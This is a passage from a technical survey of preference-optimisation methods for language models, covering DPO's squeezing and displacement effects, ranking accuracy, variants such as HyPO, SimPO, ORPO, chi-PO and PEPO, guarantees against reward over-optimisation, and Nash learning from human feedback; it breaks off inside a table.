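G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, K measures how strongly the network links its predictions on the two inputs, and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. DPO has two such terms, one that pushes the probability of yw up and one that pushes the probability of yl down. In a long response the two pushes act after different preceding text, so they don't offset each other token by token.

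Ren and Sutherland show that the downward push has a side effect. Pushing down one label in a softmax raises the logit of every other label in proportion to its current probability, so the label that was already most likely gains most. They call this the squeezing effect. The table shows one step of size 1 on the logits that pushes yl down and does nothing else:

| Case | Most likely response | yw | Others | yl |
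|---|---|---|---|---|
| yl unlikely, before | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| yl unlikely, after | 0.893 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| yl likely, before | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| yl likely, after | 0.578 | 0.107 | 0.095 | 0.220 |

When yl is already unlikely, reducing its probability further frees very little, so the most likely response gains probability from all the others, including yw. When yl is likely, most of the gain comes from yl itself. Ren and Sutherland therefore expect the problem to be worst when the responses come from another model or from people, since the policy may assign both responses a low probability. The same effect would also explain why every response they tracked became less likely during DPO, and why a policy trained for too long can start repeating phrases.

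Training on the model's own responses does not always prevent displacement, which still occurred in Razin's refusal experiment when such responses were used. If the preferred and dispreferred responses are similar, they can cause displacement even when both are likely under the model.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a 2025 thesis, proposes a simple remedy, which is to add the rejected responses to the fine-tuning data before DPO. This makes them more likely when DPO starts to lower their probability, and the other responses then lose probability more slowly. The drawback is that the model is first trained on responses that raters disliked. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and changes the optimiser instead of the data. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation,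 which computes the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher and so steers training away from those directions.

### Does the policy end up preferring yw?

A policy with a larger margin may still favour yl. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures this with ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which π(yw) is at least π(yl). Most of the public preference-tuned models it tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On AlpacaFarm, Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42%, or 54% when log-probabilities were averaged over length. Llama 2 Chat, which was trained using a reward model, did no better, with 40% and 53%. Length lowers the first score for both models because preferred responses tend to be longer and each extra token makes a response less probable.

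They also derive how low the DPO loss must go before a pair is in the right order. If c = log( πref(yl)/πref(yw) ), then π(yw) ≥ π(yl) exactly when the pair's loss is at most −log σ(β·c). At β = 0.1, training starts from a loss of 0.693, and the required loss is:

| Reference log-ratio c | 1.386 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss needed for the right order | 0.626 | 0.127 | 0.007 |

A difference of 20 or 50 is quite possible between long responses, and DPO's gradient is weak when the loss is that low. When Pythia 2.8B was trained with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs had been corrected by the time the validation loss reached its minimum. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening margins that already had the right sign.

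For IPO, some wrong rankings are permanent. Zero loss means that the margin is 1/(2β), so

log( π(yw)/π(yl) ) = log( πref(yw)/πref(yl) ) + 1/(2β).

Suppose the reference policy favours yl by c on the log scale. If c is greater than 1/(2β), the right-hand side is negative, and the trained policy still prefers yl at zero loss. At β = 0.1 the limit is 5, or odds of 148 to 1. If c is below the limit, a loss of at most (1/(2β) − c)² guarantees the right order.

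Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and even the KL-regularised optimum can rank some pairs wrongly. In their runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but as the policy moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. A low ranking accuracy shows that DPO frequently fails to make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one, contrary to what people often assume, but forcing the accuracy up can make the responses worse.

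### Mismatch with the reference policy

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, trace the problem to pairs they call pessimistic, where the reference policy favours yl. DPO's gradient can fade too early on these pairs. In their example, β = 1, log( πref(yw)/πref(yl) ) = −3, and the same log-ratio under the policy has reached −1. The margin is 2, so the gradient's weight has fallen to 0.12, although yl is still e times as likely as yw under the policy.

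Their method, HyPO, treats a pessimistic reference as neutral. It replaces the margin in the DPO loss with

log( π(yw)/π(yl) ) − max( 0, log( πref(yw)/πref(yl) ) ).

In the example, this gives −1 instead of 2, which raises the weight to 0.73. HyPO is identical to DPO when the reference favours yw.

A better reference policy would reduce the number of pessimistic pairs, but apparently many would remain. Yuan and colleagues computed the reference log-ratios on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, for three versions of Llama-3-8B. Even for the version already trained on preferences with SimPO, about 45% of pairs were pessimistic. They used the probabilities of whole responses, so some of these pairs may be pessimistic only because the preferred answer is longer.

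HyPO's reported relative improvement over DPO averages 41.2% on two instruction-following benchmarks. However, HyPO loses DPO's link to the KL-regularised objective, because on pessimistic pairs the reference policy no longer influences where the policy ends up. HyPO still acts only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so both can fall.

### Holding up the preferred response

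Several methods change the loss so that it depends on π(yw) itself, or drop the reference policy. The table gives each method's loss for the two policies from the start of the section, treating each response as one token and setting β = 1, λ = 5, α = 1 and γ = 0.

| Method | yw doubles (0.4, 0.04) | yw halves (0.1, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.095 | 1.435 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 1.012 | 2.398 |
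| SimPO | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| ORPO | 0.977 | 2.390 |

DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin when yw falls below its reference probability:

L = −E[ log σ( β·( h − λ·max( 0, log( πref(yw)/π(yw) ) ) ) ) ].

As long as yw is at or above its reference probability, this is ordinary DPO. Below it, the push on yw becomes 1 + λ times as strong as the push on yl. The margin can still go to infinity under the penalty. The penalty can also keep a poor response likely, because a rater who prefers yw has only said that it is better than yl. If both are poor, a good policy should produce neither.

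The simplest addition is a likelihood term, which continues supervised fine-tuning during preference training:

L = L_DPO − α·E[ log π(yw) ].

Here, too, the policy keeps mediocre preferred answers likely, and the effect is stronger because the term rewards increases in π(yw) even above its reference value. For a single pair with one label, the loss is lowest when the policy always produces yw, so an exact optimum would memorise the dataset. Theory offers some support for terms of this kind through a guarantee against over-optimisation. In Razin's refusal experiment, adding the term prevented the drop in refusal rates, but filtering the data raised them further.

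SimPO drops the reference policy. With nw and nl for the lengths of the two responses in tokens, its loss is

L = −E[ log σ( β·log π(yw)/nw − β·log π(yl)/nl − γ ) ].

Suppose yw has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, and yl has 50 tokens with an average of −1.2. The totals are −100 and −60, so yl is far more likely as a whole, but SimPO compares the averages and ranks yw first. The constant γ sets a target for the size of the lead, but the loss keeps falling as the lead grows beyond it. SimPO has no reference model, so it needs less memory than DPO and its loss doesn't depend on how well a reference ranked the pair.

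However, nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the policy near its starting point, so only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far it moves. Yuan and colleagues say that training is markedly less robust without such a constraint in the loss. As with length-averaged IPO, the averages are not the probabilities that the model samples from. SimPO also does not prevent displacement, as the table shows, because its loss still depends only on the difference between the two averages.

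ORPO also works without a reference policy but includes a likelihood term. Let p̄(y) be the exponential of a response's average log-probability per token. The loss is

L = −E[ log p̄(yw) ] − α·E[ log σ( log-odds of p̄(yw) − log-odds of p̄(yl) ) ].

The first term of ORPO's loss is supervised fine-tuning, so a developer can do both stages of training at once. The second widens the gap in likelihood between the two responses. ORPO therefore resists displacement, but it also trains the policy to imitate the preferred responses and sets no explicit limit on how far the policy moves.

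A developer could also reduce the squeezing by weakening the push on yl that causes it, but this might make the model generalise less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examined DPO's two pushes separately and found that the downward one works against the overall direction of training at first, but later shapes behaviour on prompts unlike the training data. The paper suggests that this may partly explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

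### Keeping the reference where it is good

Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, raise an objection that goes beyond these repairs. They argue that DPO, IPO and related losses cannot improve a policy where the reference is poor without damaging it where the reference is already ideal. When π equals πref, the margin is zero whatever raters prefer. Moving the margin away from zero almost always lowers the DPO and IPO losses further, so training moves the policy away from the reference even where the reference is ideal.

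Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, develop the argument and define the ideal policy π* as the one whose probabilities match the preferences:

π*(y1)/( π*(y1) + π*(y2) ) = p(y1 ≻ y2).

Suppose there are two prompts, each with two possible responses, and 80% of raters prefer y1 for both. The ideal π(y1) is then 0.8. The reference policy has this value for one prompt and 0.5 for the other. At β = 1, the optimal values of π(y1) are:

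| Reference π(y1) | Ideal | DPO | IPO | Explicit objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

DPO gets the second prompt exactly right and overshoots on the first. A larger β would reduce the overshoot but leave the second prompt below 0.8. The reward-model pipeline behaves the same way because it has the same optimum as DPO.

Hu and colleagues propose two explicit objectives, so called because they don't derive the loss from an implicit reward. The first is

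L = E[ log( 1 + π(yl)/π(yw) ) ] + β·KL(πref ‖ π).

Matching the preferences minimises the first term, and matching the reference minimises the second. If the reference is already ideal, the same policy minimises both. The KL divergence averages over responses from πref, so a developer can estimate it from unlabelled text generated once before training. This term also distinguishes the two policies at the start of the section. At β = 1, the loss is 0.320 when the probability of yw doubles and 0.597 when it halves.

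The second objective compares pairwise probabilities. Write q(π) for π(yw)/( π(yw) + π(yl) ), and let w be a weight between 0 and 1:

L = E[ ( q(π) − [ w·q(πref) + (1 − w) ] )² ].

Averaged over raters, the target is a mixture of the reference policy's preference and the raters'. The table uses w = 0.5. This version needs no extra samples, but it depends only on the ratio of π(yw) to π(yl), so it cannot prevent displacement. Long responses can also differ in log-probability by 30 or more. q(π) is then almost exactly 0 or 1 and its gradient nearly vanishes, so a badly misranked pair would hardly change unless the developer averages log-probabilities over length.

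Whether 0.94 is worse than 0.80 depends on what the policy is for. A policy that matches the preferences preserves variety and produces the minority's choice as often as raters prefer it. But if each user sees one answer, a policy with π(y1) = 0.8 gives a random rater the response they prefer 68% of the time, compared with 76% at 0.94 and 80% for always choosing y1. As β goes to zero, DPO and IPO approach always choosing y1 (DPO only if no preference is deterministic), while the explicit objectives approach π*. Hu and colleagues consider the collapse onto one response a defect, though they grant that the choice may depend on the application.

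Their small artificial tests confirm the theory. With ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and very weak regularisation, the first explicit objective recovered all three, whereas DPO and IPO put all the probability on the first response. They also trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and on film reviews. GPT-4 judged the responses, and both explicit objectives had higher win rates than DPO and IPO. But an overall win rate does not show whether the policy kept the reference model's good answers, so the preservation property is still supported only by the theory and the artificial tests.

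## Which variants have guarantees against over-optimisation?

Three variants of DPO have guarantees against over-optimisation: χPO, DPO with an added supervised loss, and PEPO. Each is proven to train a policy that does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the comparisons cover well. DPO itself has no such guarantee, because it relies as heavily on a reward estimated from two comparisons as on one estimated from two thousand. The proofs assume conditions that language-model training meets only in part, so only experiments can show how much the variants help.

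### Coverage of one policy and of all policies

Coverage describes how well the sampling policy μ includes the responses that another policy π would give. A common measure is

C(π) = E[ π(y)/μ(y) ], with y drawn from π.

C(π) is 1 when π equals μ and grows as π puts more probability on responses that μ rarely produces, so a low value means good coverage. Suppose μ produces response A with probability 0.9 and each of 100 other responses with probability 0.001. A policy that always answers A has C = 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1, while a policy that always gives the same one of the rare responses has C = 1,000.

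Some methods can match a policy π using a number of comparisons that depends only on C(π), called single-policy concentrability. For others, the number depends on the largest C of any policy the model could become, called all-policy concentrability. In the example, the largest C is 1,000, even if the best policy always answers A.

A method that ignores the error in its reward estimates needs the second, stronger kind of coverage. Suppose the true reward is 1 for A and 0 for the rare responses. The estimate for A has a standard error of 0.05, but the estimate for each rare response has a standard error of 1 because it appears in so few comparisons. The highest of the 100 rare responses' estimates will typically be about 2.5, so a method that maximises the estimated reward picks a response whose true reward is 0. The KL penalty may not prevent this. With πref equal to μ and β = 0.1, the KL-regularised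 optimum makes the rare response with the highest estimate about 3,600 times as likely as A.

### What DPO and the pipeline need

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO and IPO need data that covers all policies, while the reward-model pipeline can work with less coverage. They call the pipeline "online" because it generates responses during training, although its reward model is trained on a fixed set of comparisons.

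Their condition for offline methods is that π(y)/πref(y) stays below some constant for every policy and every response. If any policy is allowed, no reference policy satisfies this with a useful constant. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, so πref gives at least one of them a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less, and for a policy that always produces that response the ratio is about 10⁴⁷⁰ or more.

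They show that DPO can fail without this condition, using an example with three responses, y1, y2 and y3. The reference policy produces only y1 and y2. Suppose the implicit rewards of y1 and y2 are both 0.01 too low. The difference between them is still correct, but at β = 0.1 their probabilities add up to only e^(−0.1) = 0.905. The remaining 0.095 goes to y3, which appears in no comparison. Because πref(y3) is zero, the KL divergence is infinite. A real language model gives every response some probability, so its divergence would be finite, but if πref(y3) were 10⁻⁵⁰, y3 alone would still add about 11 to it.

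The pipeline can fail in the same way if the reward model gives y3 an unlimited score. Song and colleagues rule this out by assuming that rewards lie between −R and R, since developers routinely clip or normalise them. The pipeline's KL divergence from the reference policy is then at most 2R/β, and the reference policy only has to cover policies within that distance. This may still be a demanding requirement. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the pipeline's optimum can make a response up to e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The paper acknowledges that this ratio can be exponentially large even when the KL divergence is bounded.

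Shared parameters can help a policy learn to favour a good response that is missing from the data. In another of the paper's examples, the logits of three responses are linear in the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose raters compare only the first two responses and prefer the second. Training then raises the weight of the second feature and lowers that of the first. Starting from equal probabilities, a margin of 2 gives the three responses probabilities of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. The preferred response has become less likely, but most of the probability has moved to the third response, which is the best of the three if the true rewards are linear in the same features.

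As a practical remedy, Song and colleagues add a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimate the penalty from unlabelled responses generated by the current policy. They call this hybrid preference optimisation, or HyPO, a name that Yuan and colleagues later gave to an unrelated method. On Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B, Song and colleagues' method had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 69. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after their method. The penalty requires generating text during training, but no reward model or new labels.

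### Pessimism

A pessimistic method scores each response by a cautious estimate r⁻ that is very unlikely to exceed the true reward r. In the example with 100 rare responses, subtracting three standard errors from each estimate gives A a score of about 0.85 and the rare response with the highest estimate a score of about −0.5, so the method chooses A.

It takes only two steps to see why this removes the need to cover every policy. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest average cautious score, and compare it with any other policy π. If r⁻ never exceeds r, then

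E_π[r] − E_π̂[r] ≤ E_π[r] − E_π̂[r⁻] ≤ E_π[ r − r⁻ ].

The first step uses r⁻ ≤ r, and the second uses the fact that π̂ does at least as well as π on the cautious score. Only errors on the responses of π remain. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their average is at most

√( C(π)·E_μ[ (r − r⁻)² ] ),

where the second factor is the average squared error on the kind of responses that raters compared. Errors on other responses no longer matter, as long as the estimates there are cautious enough.

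However, a pessimistic method will pass over an excellent response if few comparisons include it. The uncertainty of a reward estimate is also hard to compute for a language model. The three variants of DPO avoid this difficulty in different ways.

### χPO: a higher price for rare responses

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build pessimism into the penalty. Their method, χPO, replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z = π(y)/πref(y).

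This comes from a general recipe for replacing the KL penalty. An f-divergence is an average of the form E[f(z)], with y drawn from πref and f a convex function. Maximising the expected reward minus β times this divergence, under the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, gives

r(y) = β·f′(z) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, as β·log Z does in DPO. Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that a class of divergences therefore yields DPO-like losses, and this generalisation is called f-DPO. For the KL divergence, f(z) = z·log z, whose derivative is DPO's logarithm plus a constant.

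The χ²-divergence has f(z) = ½(z − 1)². If the compared responses come from πref, then C(π) = 1 + 2·D_χ²(π ‖ πref), so penalising the χ²-divergence directly penalises poor coverage. But the χ² penalty alone can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, and we then can't tell from the policy how bad the response is. For example, if the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.2 is enough to reduce the worse one's probability to zero. Adding a KL penalty prevents this, because the slope of z·log z goes to −∞ as z goes to 0. The slope of the combined penalty is z + log z, again up to a constant.

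The next table shows the ratio z for different implied rewards, before normalisation.

| Implied reward | −5β | β | 5β | 10β | 50β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty (DPO) | 0.0067 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,000 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| KL plus χ² penalty (χPO) | 0.0067 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 46 |

The two penalties have almost the same effect on bad responses, but under χPO the ratio grows only about linearly with the reward. In the example with 100 rare responses, the same estimates and β of 0.1 would leave A with a probability of about 0.9 and raise the luckiest rare response from 0.001 to only about 0.013.

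The full loss also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards:

L_χPO(π) = −E[ log σ( clip( β·( zw + log zw ) − β·( zl + log zl ) ) ) ],

where clip limits its argument to the range from −2R to 2R, and R is the largest possible true reward.

The guarantee compares the trained policy π̂ with any other policy π by their average true reward J. With n preference pairs, a suitable β and a probability of at least 1 − δ,

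J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ constant · V·e^(2R)·√( C(π)·log(|Π|/δ)/n ).

|Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and V is a bound on the gaps between implicit rewards. The proof assumes that both responses in each pair are independent draws from πref, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and R, and that the model can represent the exact optimum. The right β depends on C(π), which nobody knows. With a β chosen without that knowledge, C(π) replaces its square root in the bound. If C(π) is 100, the bound then calls for 10,000 times as many comparisons as for a perfectly covered policy, instead of 100 times as many.

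The theorem is more useful for showing how the error scales than for estimating its size. The factor e^(2R) is about 22,000 at R = 5. If every setting of the 16-bit weights of an 8-billion-parameter model counts as a separate policy, log|Π| is about 9 × 10¹⁰, whereas Stiennon's dataset has n = 64,832. The bound would then be larger than any possible loss of reward.

### Missing responses and one-sided labels

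The z term protects against poor coverage, but it does not solve the problem of deterministic labels. Suppose two responses are equally likely and a single label favours y1. As π(y2) approaches zero, so does z for y2, and log z goes to −∞. Without the clip, the χPO loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows to infinity, just as in DPO.

The clip removes this incentive. With R = 1, the loss becomes flat, like the hinge loss, once π(y1) reaches 0.74 at β = 1, or 0.525 at β = 10. Clipping DPO's margin in the same way would still leave the coverage problem.

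Either problem can occur without the other. With two possible responses and one label, coverage is complete, but the preference looks deterministic. If a thousand raters judge one pair from a vast number of possible responses, the estimated preference for that pair is accurate but gives no direct information about the other responses. The theory of χPO covers only poor coverage, and sets aside the problem of apparently deterministic preferences by assuming that the gaps between implicit rewards are bounded.

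### DPO with a supervised loss

Adding a likelihood term to DPO, which some developers do to keep preferred responses from becoming less likely, can also be a form of pessimism. Liu and colleagues showed this in 2024 for the loss

L = L_DPO − α·β·E[ log π(y) ], with y drawn from a baseline policy π0.

To see the connection, imagine an opponent who chooses the reward function. The opponent wants the developer's policy to look as bad as possible compared with π0, but pays a cost for rewards that fit the comparisons badly. The developer picks the policy that does best in this worst case. Now suppose the opponent has to move first. For a given reward r, the best KL-regularised policy π_r achieves an objective of β·log Z, and the opponent minimises

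β·log Z − E_π0[r] + the weighted reward-model loss of r.

Since r = β·log( π_r/πref ) + β·log Z, the first two terms equal, up to a constant, −β·E_π0[ log π_r ], the supervised loss on the baseline's responses. The reward-model loss of r equals the DPO loss of π_r, so the terms add up to the loss above.

The opponent can move first without changing the result only if certain convexity conditions hold. Roughly, the network must be able to represent a blend of any two models it can represent, which is not true of neural networks. Huang and colleagues show that without convexity, this loss has no guarantee based on coverage of a single policy.

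The baseline must be a policy whose responses μ covers well. The preferred responses in the dataset meet this condition. If both responses in a pair are drawn independently from μ, the preferred one is y with probability 2·μ(y)·g(y), where g(y) is the average win rate of y. This probability is at most 2·μ(y), since a win rate cannot exceed 1. Barla and colleagues object that using this baseline amounts to knowing μ, but computing the loss requires only samples, which the dataset contains.

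### PEPO: agreement between several policies

Barla and colleagues propose PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation), which makes no assumption about where the compared responses came from. This is useful because many public datasets contain responses from proprietary models, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute. PEPO splits the preference pairs into L disjoint subsets and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each. To generate text, it scores each response by the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it.

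Here is a small example with two policies and three responses:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Second policy | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Combined policy | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 1 |

The high values that the first policy gives response 2 and the second gives response 3 may each result from chance labels in one subset. Taking the minimum gives a response a high value only if all the policies do.

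Summing the minimum over all possible responses is infeasible, but rejection sampling doesn't require the sum. PEPO draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's own probability. With draws from the first policy in the example, it always accepts responses 1 and 3 and accepts response 2 one time in six. Overall it accepts 75% of draws, and the accepted responses follow the combined policy exactly. The more the policies disagree, the more draws it needs.

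The theoretical version also adjusts each policy's probabilities by a factor that puts the implicit rewards on a common scale. Computing this factor requires other comparisons on the same prompt, which a developer won't have for a new prompt. In training, it shifts the DPO loss so that k wins in N comparisons count as k wins in N + 2. A single win then counts as one win in three, which keeps the policy from treating it as certain.

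The guarantee is for the tabular setting, in which every prompt and every response has its own parameters. The loss in the KL-regularised objective is of order

√( C(π)·e^R·|X|·|A|²/n ),

leaving out logarithmic terms, where |X| and |A| are the numbers of possible prompts and responses. With 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses, this bound is useless as a number. The theorem also requires far more policies than the experiments used. In a test with one prompt and 20 possible responses, three policies worked best, whereas the formula asks for 32 at δ = 0.05.

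The next table lists what each of the three guarantees requires. Its last column shows how the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the chosen policy grows with coverage C.

| Method | What it needs from μ | Policies covered | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | μ equals πref | General | C/ε², or C²/ε² if C is unknown |
| DPO with supervised loss | Responses from a baseline that μ covers | Convex classes | C⁴/ε² |
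| PEPO | Nothing | Tabular only | C/ε² |

The entry for the supervised loss is what Barla and colleagues calculate for the tabular case, although a footnote in their paper implies C²/ε². They describe a guarantee for general policies and an unknown μ as the most important open question.

All three guarantees also assume the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that coverage of one policy is not enough when preferences are arbitrary and the aim is a policy that no other policy beats. For this setting, they offer an iterative version of χPO that requires an intermediate kind of coverage.

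### How the three methods compare in experiments

Barla and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a mixture of models including GPT-4. They used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to judge the trained models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts against the starting models' answers. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell substantially. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, provided it used at least two policies for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama. Using more than two made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each policy trained on less data. The table gives each method's win rate at its best epoch.

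| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The team also trained Yi-34B and reports that PEPO performs convincingly at that scale too.

The comparison probably favours PEPO. The team used one setting for each rival method and a single random seed, although tuning β often matters more than the choice of loss. Their supervised term imitated both preferred and rejected responses to approximate μ, whereas Liu and colleagues suggest using the preferred ones. UltraFeedback also violates χPO's assumption that the responses come from πref.

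A small artificial test shows how much this assumption matters. It has three responses, and the best one makes up 93% of the samples. When πref equals μ, both χPO and PEPO beat DPO. When πref gives the best response a probability of only 0.00025, χPO fails to find it but PEPO still does. Barla and colleagues explain that χPO treats a response that is rare under πref as if its reward were uncertain. More accurate estimates would not have helped much, because even the exact optimum of χPO's objective gives the best response a probability of only about 0.12 with the test's average rewards of 1.5 and 1 and β = 0.001. A smaller β would have raised this probability.

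The large experiments did not use the version of PEPO that has the main guarantee. As training progressed, the policies agreed on so few responses that exact rejection sampling took about 80 hours on one GPU to answer the AlpacaEval prompts. The team therefore took the minimum separately for each token and renormalised, which took about 1.25 hours. They also prove a one-policy bound for this version, but it contains an error term that the extra pessimism can increase. In addition, they replaced the theoretical shift in the loss with a constant of 0.1. With a constant shift, the loss on a pair with one label again has no finite minimum, so each policy can overfit such pairs as DPO does.

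PEPO's policies share one frozen model and differ only in small adapters, each adding about 0.5–1.5% to the number of parameters, so memory is not a serious obstacle. Because the policies train in parallel on subsets of the data, an epoch for Llama took 0.9 hours with four policies and 3.6 hours with one. Generation needs more computation, because every policy has to evaluate each token. PEPO also produces a sampling procedure rather than a single set of weights, so developers cannot use it as the starting point for further training.

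### Private labels, corrupted labels and hidden representations

*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts χPO to labels that are private or partly corrupted. It replaces the logistic loss with the squared difference between the predicted preference probability and the label. For a single label, this is the Savage loss applied to χPO's clipped margin. The Savage loss limits the influence of mistaken labels.

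To protect raters' privacy, labels can be flipped at random before being stored. At a privacy level of ε = 1, 27% of them are flipped. Square χPO scales the labels up by (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), here 2.16, so that they are correct on average. The Square χPO paper claims the best possible rate for private labels using coverage of one policy, and the first guarantee for general policies when some labels are replaced with arbitrary ones. Such corruption does more harm after the random flipping than before it, because the scaling then magnifies the corrupted labels too.

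GANPO, a method from early 2026, regularises the model's internal representations instead of its probabilities. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce it in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, where they argue that similar wording need not mean similar content. For example, "Hi there" shares more tokens with "Hit there" but is closer in meaning to "Good morning to you". GANPO trains two additional networks, one for preferred responses and one for rejected ones, to distinguish the policy's final-layer representations from the reference model's. It also trains the policy to make the representations indistinguishable while minimising the DPO or SimPO loss.

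GANPO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 27.8% to 29.7% on Gemma2-2B and from 32.3% to 33.9% on Llama-3-8B, with similar gains for SimPO. The paper offers no coverage guarantee. The regulariser acts only on the stored responses, so it does not directly constrain the policy on responses outside the data.

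## What changes when comparisons are collected during training?

The methods discussed so far train on a fixed set of comparisons, which contains little information about responses outside it. Online training compares responses that the current policy produces, so a response that gains probability is soon compared with others. This also changes the objective, because IPO scores a response by how often it beats responses from μ. If μ is the current policy, the scores change as the policy does, and training can settle only at an equilibrium, where the policy is the best reply to itself.

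### The choice of opponents

IPO's optimum can change with μ, the distribution of opponents, even when the raters' preferences stay the same. Suppose raters always prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and the reference policy is uniform. If μ is also uniform, every response has an average win rate of 0.5, so IPO leaves the reference policy unchanged. If μ is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), most opponents are a, which c always beats. The win rates of a, b and c are then 0.50, 0.15 and 0.85, and at β = 0.1 IPO's optimum gives c a probability of 0.97.

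The choice of opponents can matter even when preferences form a consistent ranking. Suppose 51% of raters prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. A beats both B and C by majority, but under a uniform μ its average win rate is 0.51 and B's is 0.66, because B always beats C. IPO favours A only if C makes up less than 2% of the samples. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed μ always gives the highest probability to a response that beats every other by majority, even with a uniform reference policy. Whenever such a response exists, some μ does put it first, but finding that μ requires knowing something about the preferences in advance.

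IPO ranks responses in the same order for every μ, relative to the reference policy, if preferences never get weaker as two responses get further apart in the ranking. This condition holds under the Bradley–Terry model, among others. But μ still affects how far apart IPO puts the responses. For example, suppose A beats B 80% of the time, and there are many poor responses, which A beats 99% of the time and B beats 96% of the time. If 99% of the samples are poor responses, A and B have similar win rates, and at β = 0.1 IPO raises the odds of A against B by a factor of only 1.4. If the samples are A and B in equal numbers, the factor is 20. A policy that already produces good responses therefore separates them more sharply when they are compared with its own samples.

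### A game between two policies

One way to avoid depending on an arbitrary μ is to look for a policy that does well against every opponent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define a game in which two players each choose a policy. If the first chooses π and the second chooses π', the first player's payoff is

p(π ≻ π') − β·KL(π ‖ πref) + β·KL(π' ‖ πref),

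where p(π ≻ π') is the probability that a rater prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π'. Each player wants to win comparisons and pays for moving away from the reference policy. The two payoffs always add up to 1.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one, in which both players use the same policy π*. If the opponent's policy is held fixed, the first player faces the IPO objective with that policy as μ, so π* must satisfy

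π*(y) ∝ πref(y)·exp( p(y ≻ π*)/β ).

This is IPO's closed form with π* on both sides. It describes the equilibrium but doesn't give a direct way to calculate it.

At the equilibrium, no alternative gets a payoff above one half. Rearranging the payoffs gives, for every policy π',

p(π* ≻ π') ≥ ½ + β·[ KL(π* ‖ πref) − KL(π' ‖ πref) ].

A rival policy can therefore win more than half of its comparisons with π* only by moving further from the reference policy than π* does. Without the KL penalty, no policy can win more than half of its comparisons with π*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls a policy with this property a von Neumann winner. With the penalty, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies π* with the quantal response equilibrium from economics, in which players choose better options more often but not always.

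### Why an equilibrium suits cycles

In the cycle of a, b and c, a policy that always gives the same answer loses every comparison with a policy that always gives the answer that beats it. The uniform policy wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent, and it is the equilibrium at every β when the reference policy is also uniform. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures a policy's distance from equilibrium by how far its payoff falls below one half against its worst-case opponent. This shortfall is 0 for the uniform policy and at least 0.5 for a policy that always answers c.

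Munos and colleagues give an example in which disagreement between three groups produces a cycle. Each group cares about only one of the three possible comparisons:

| Group | Share of raters | Preference | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30.3% | y2 over y1 | Indifferent |
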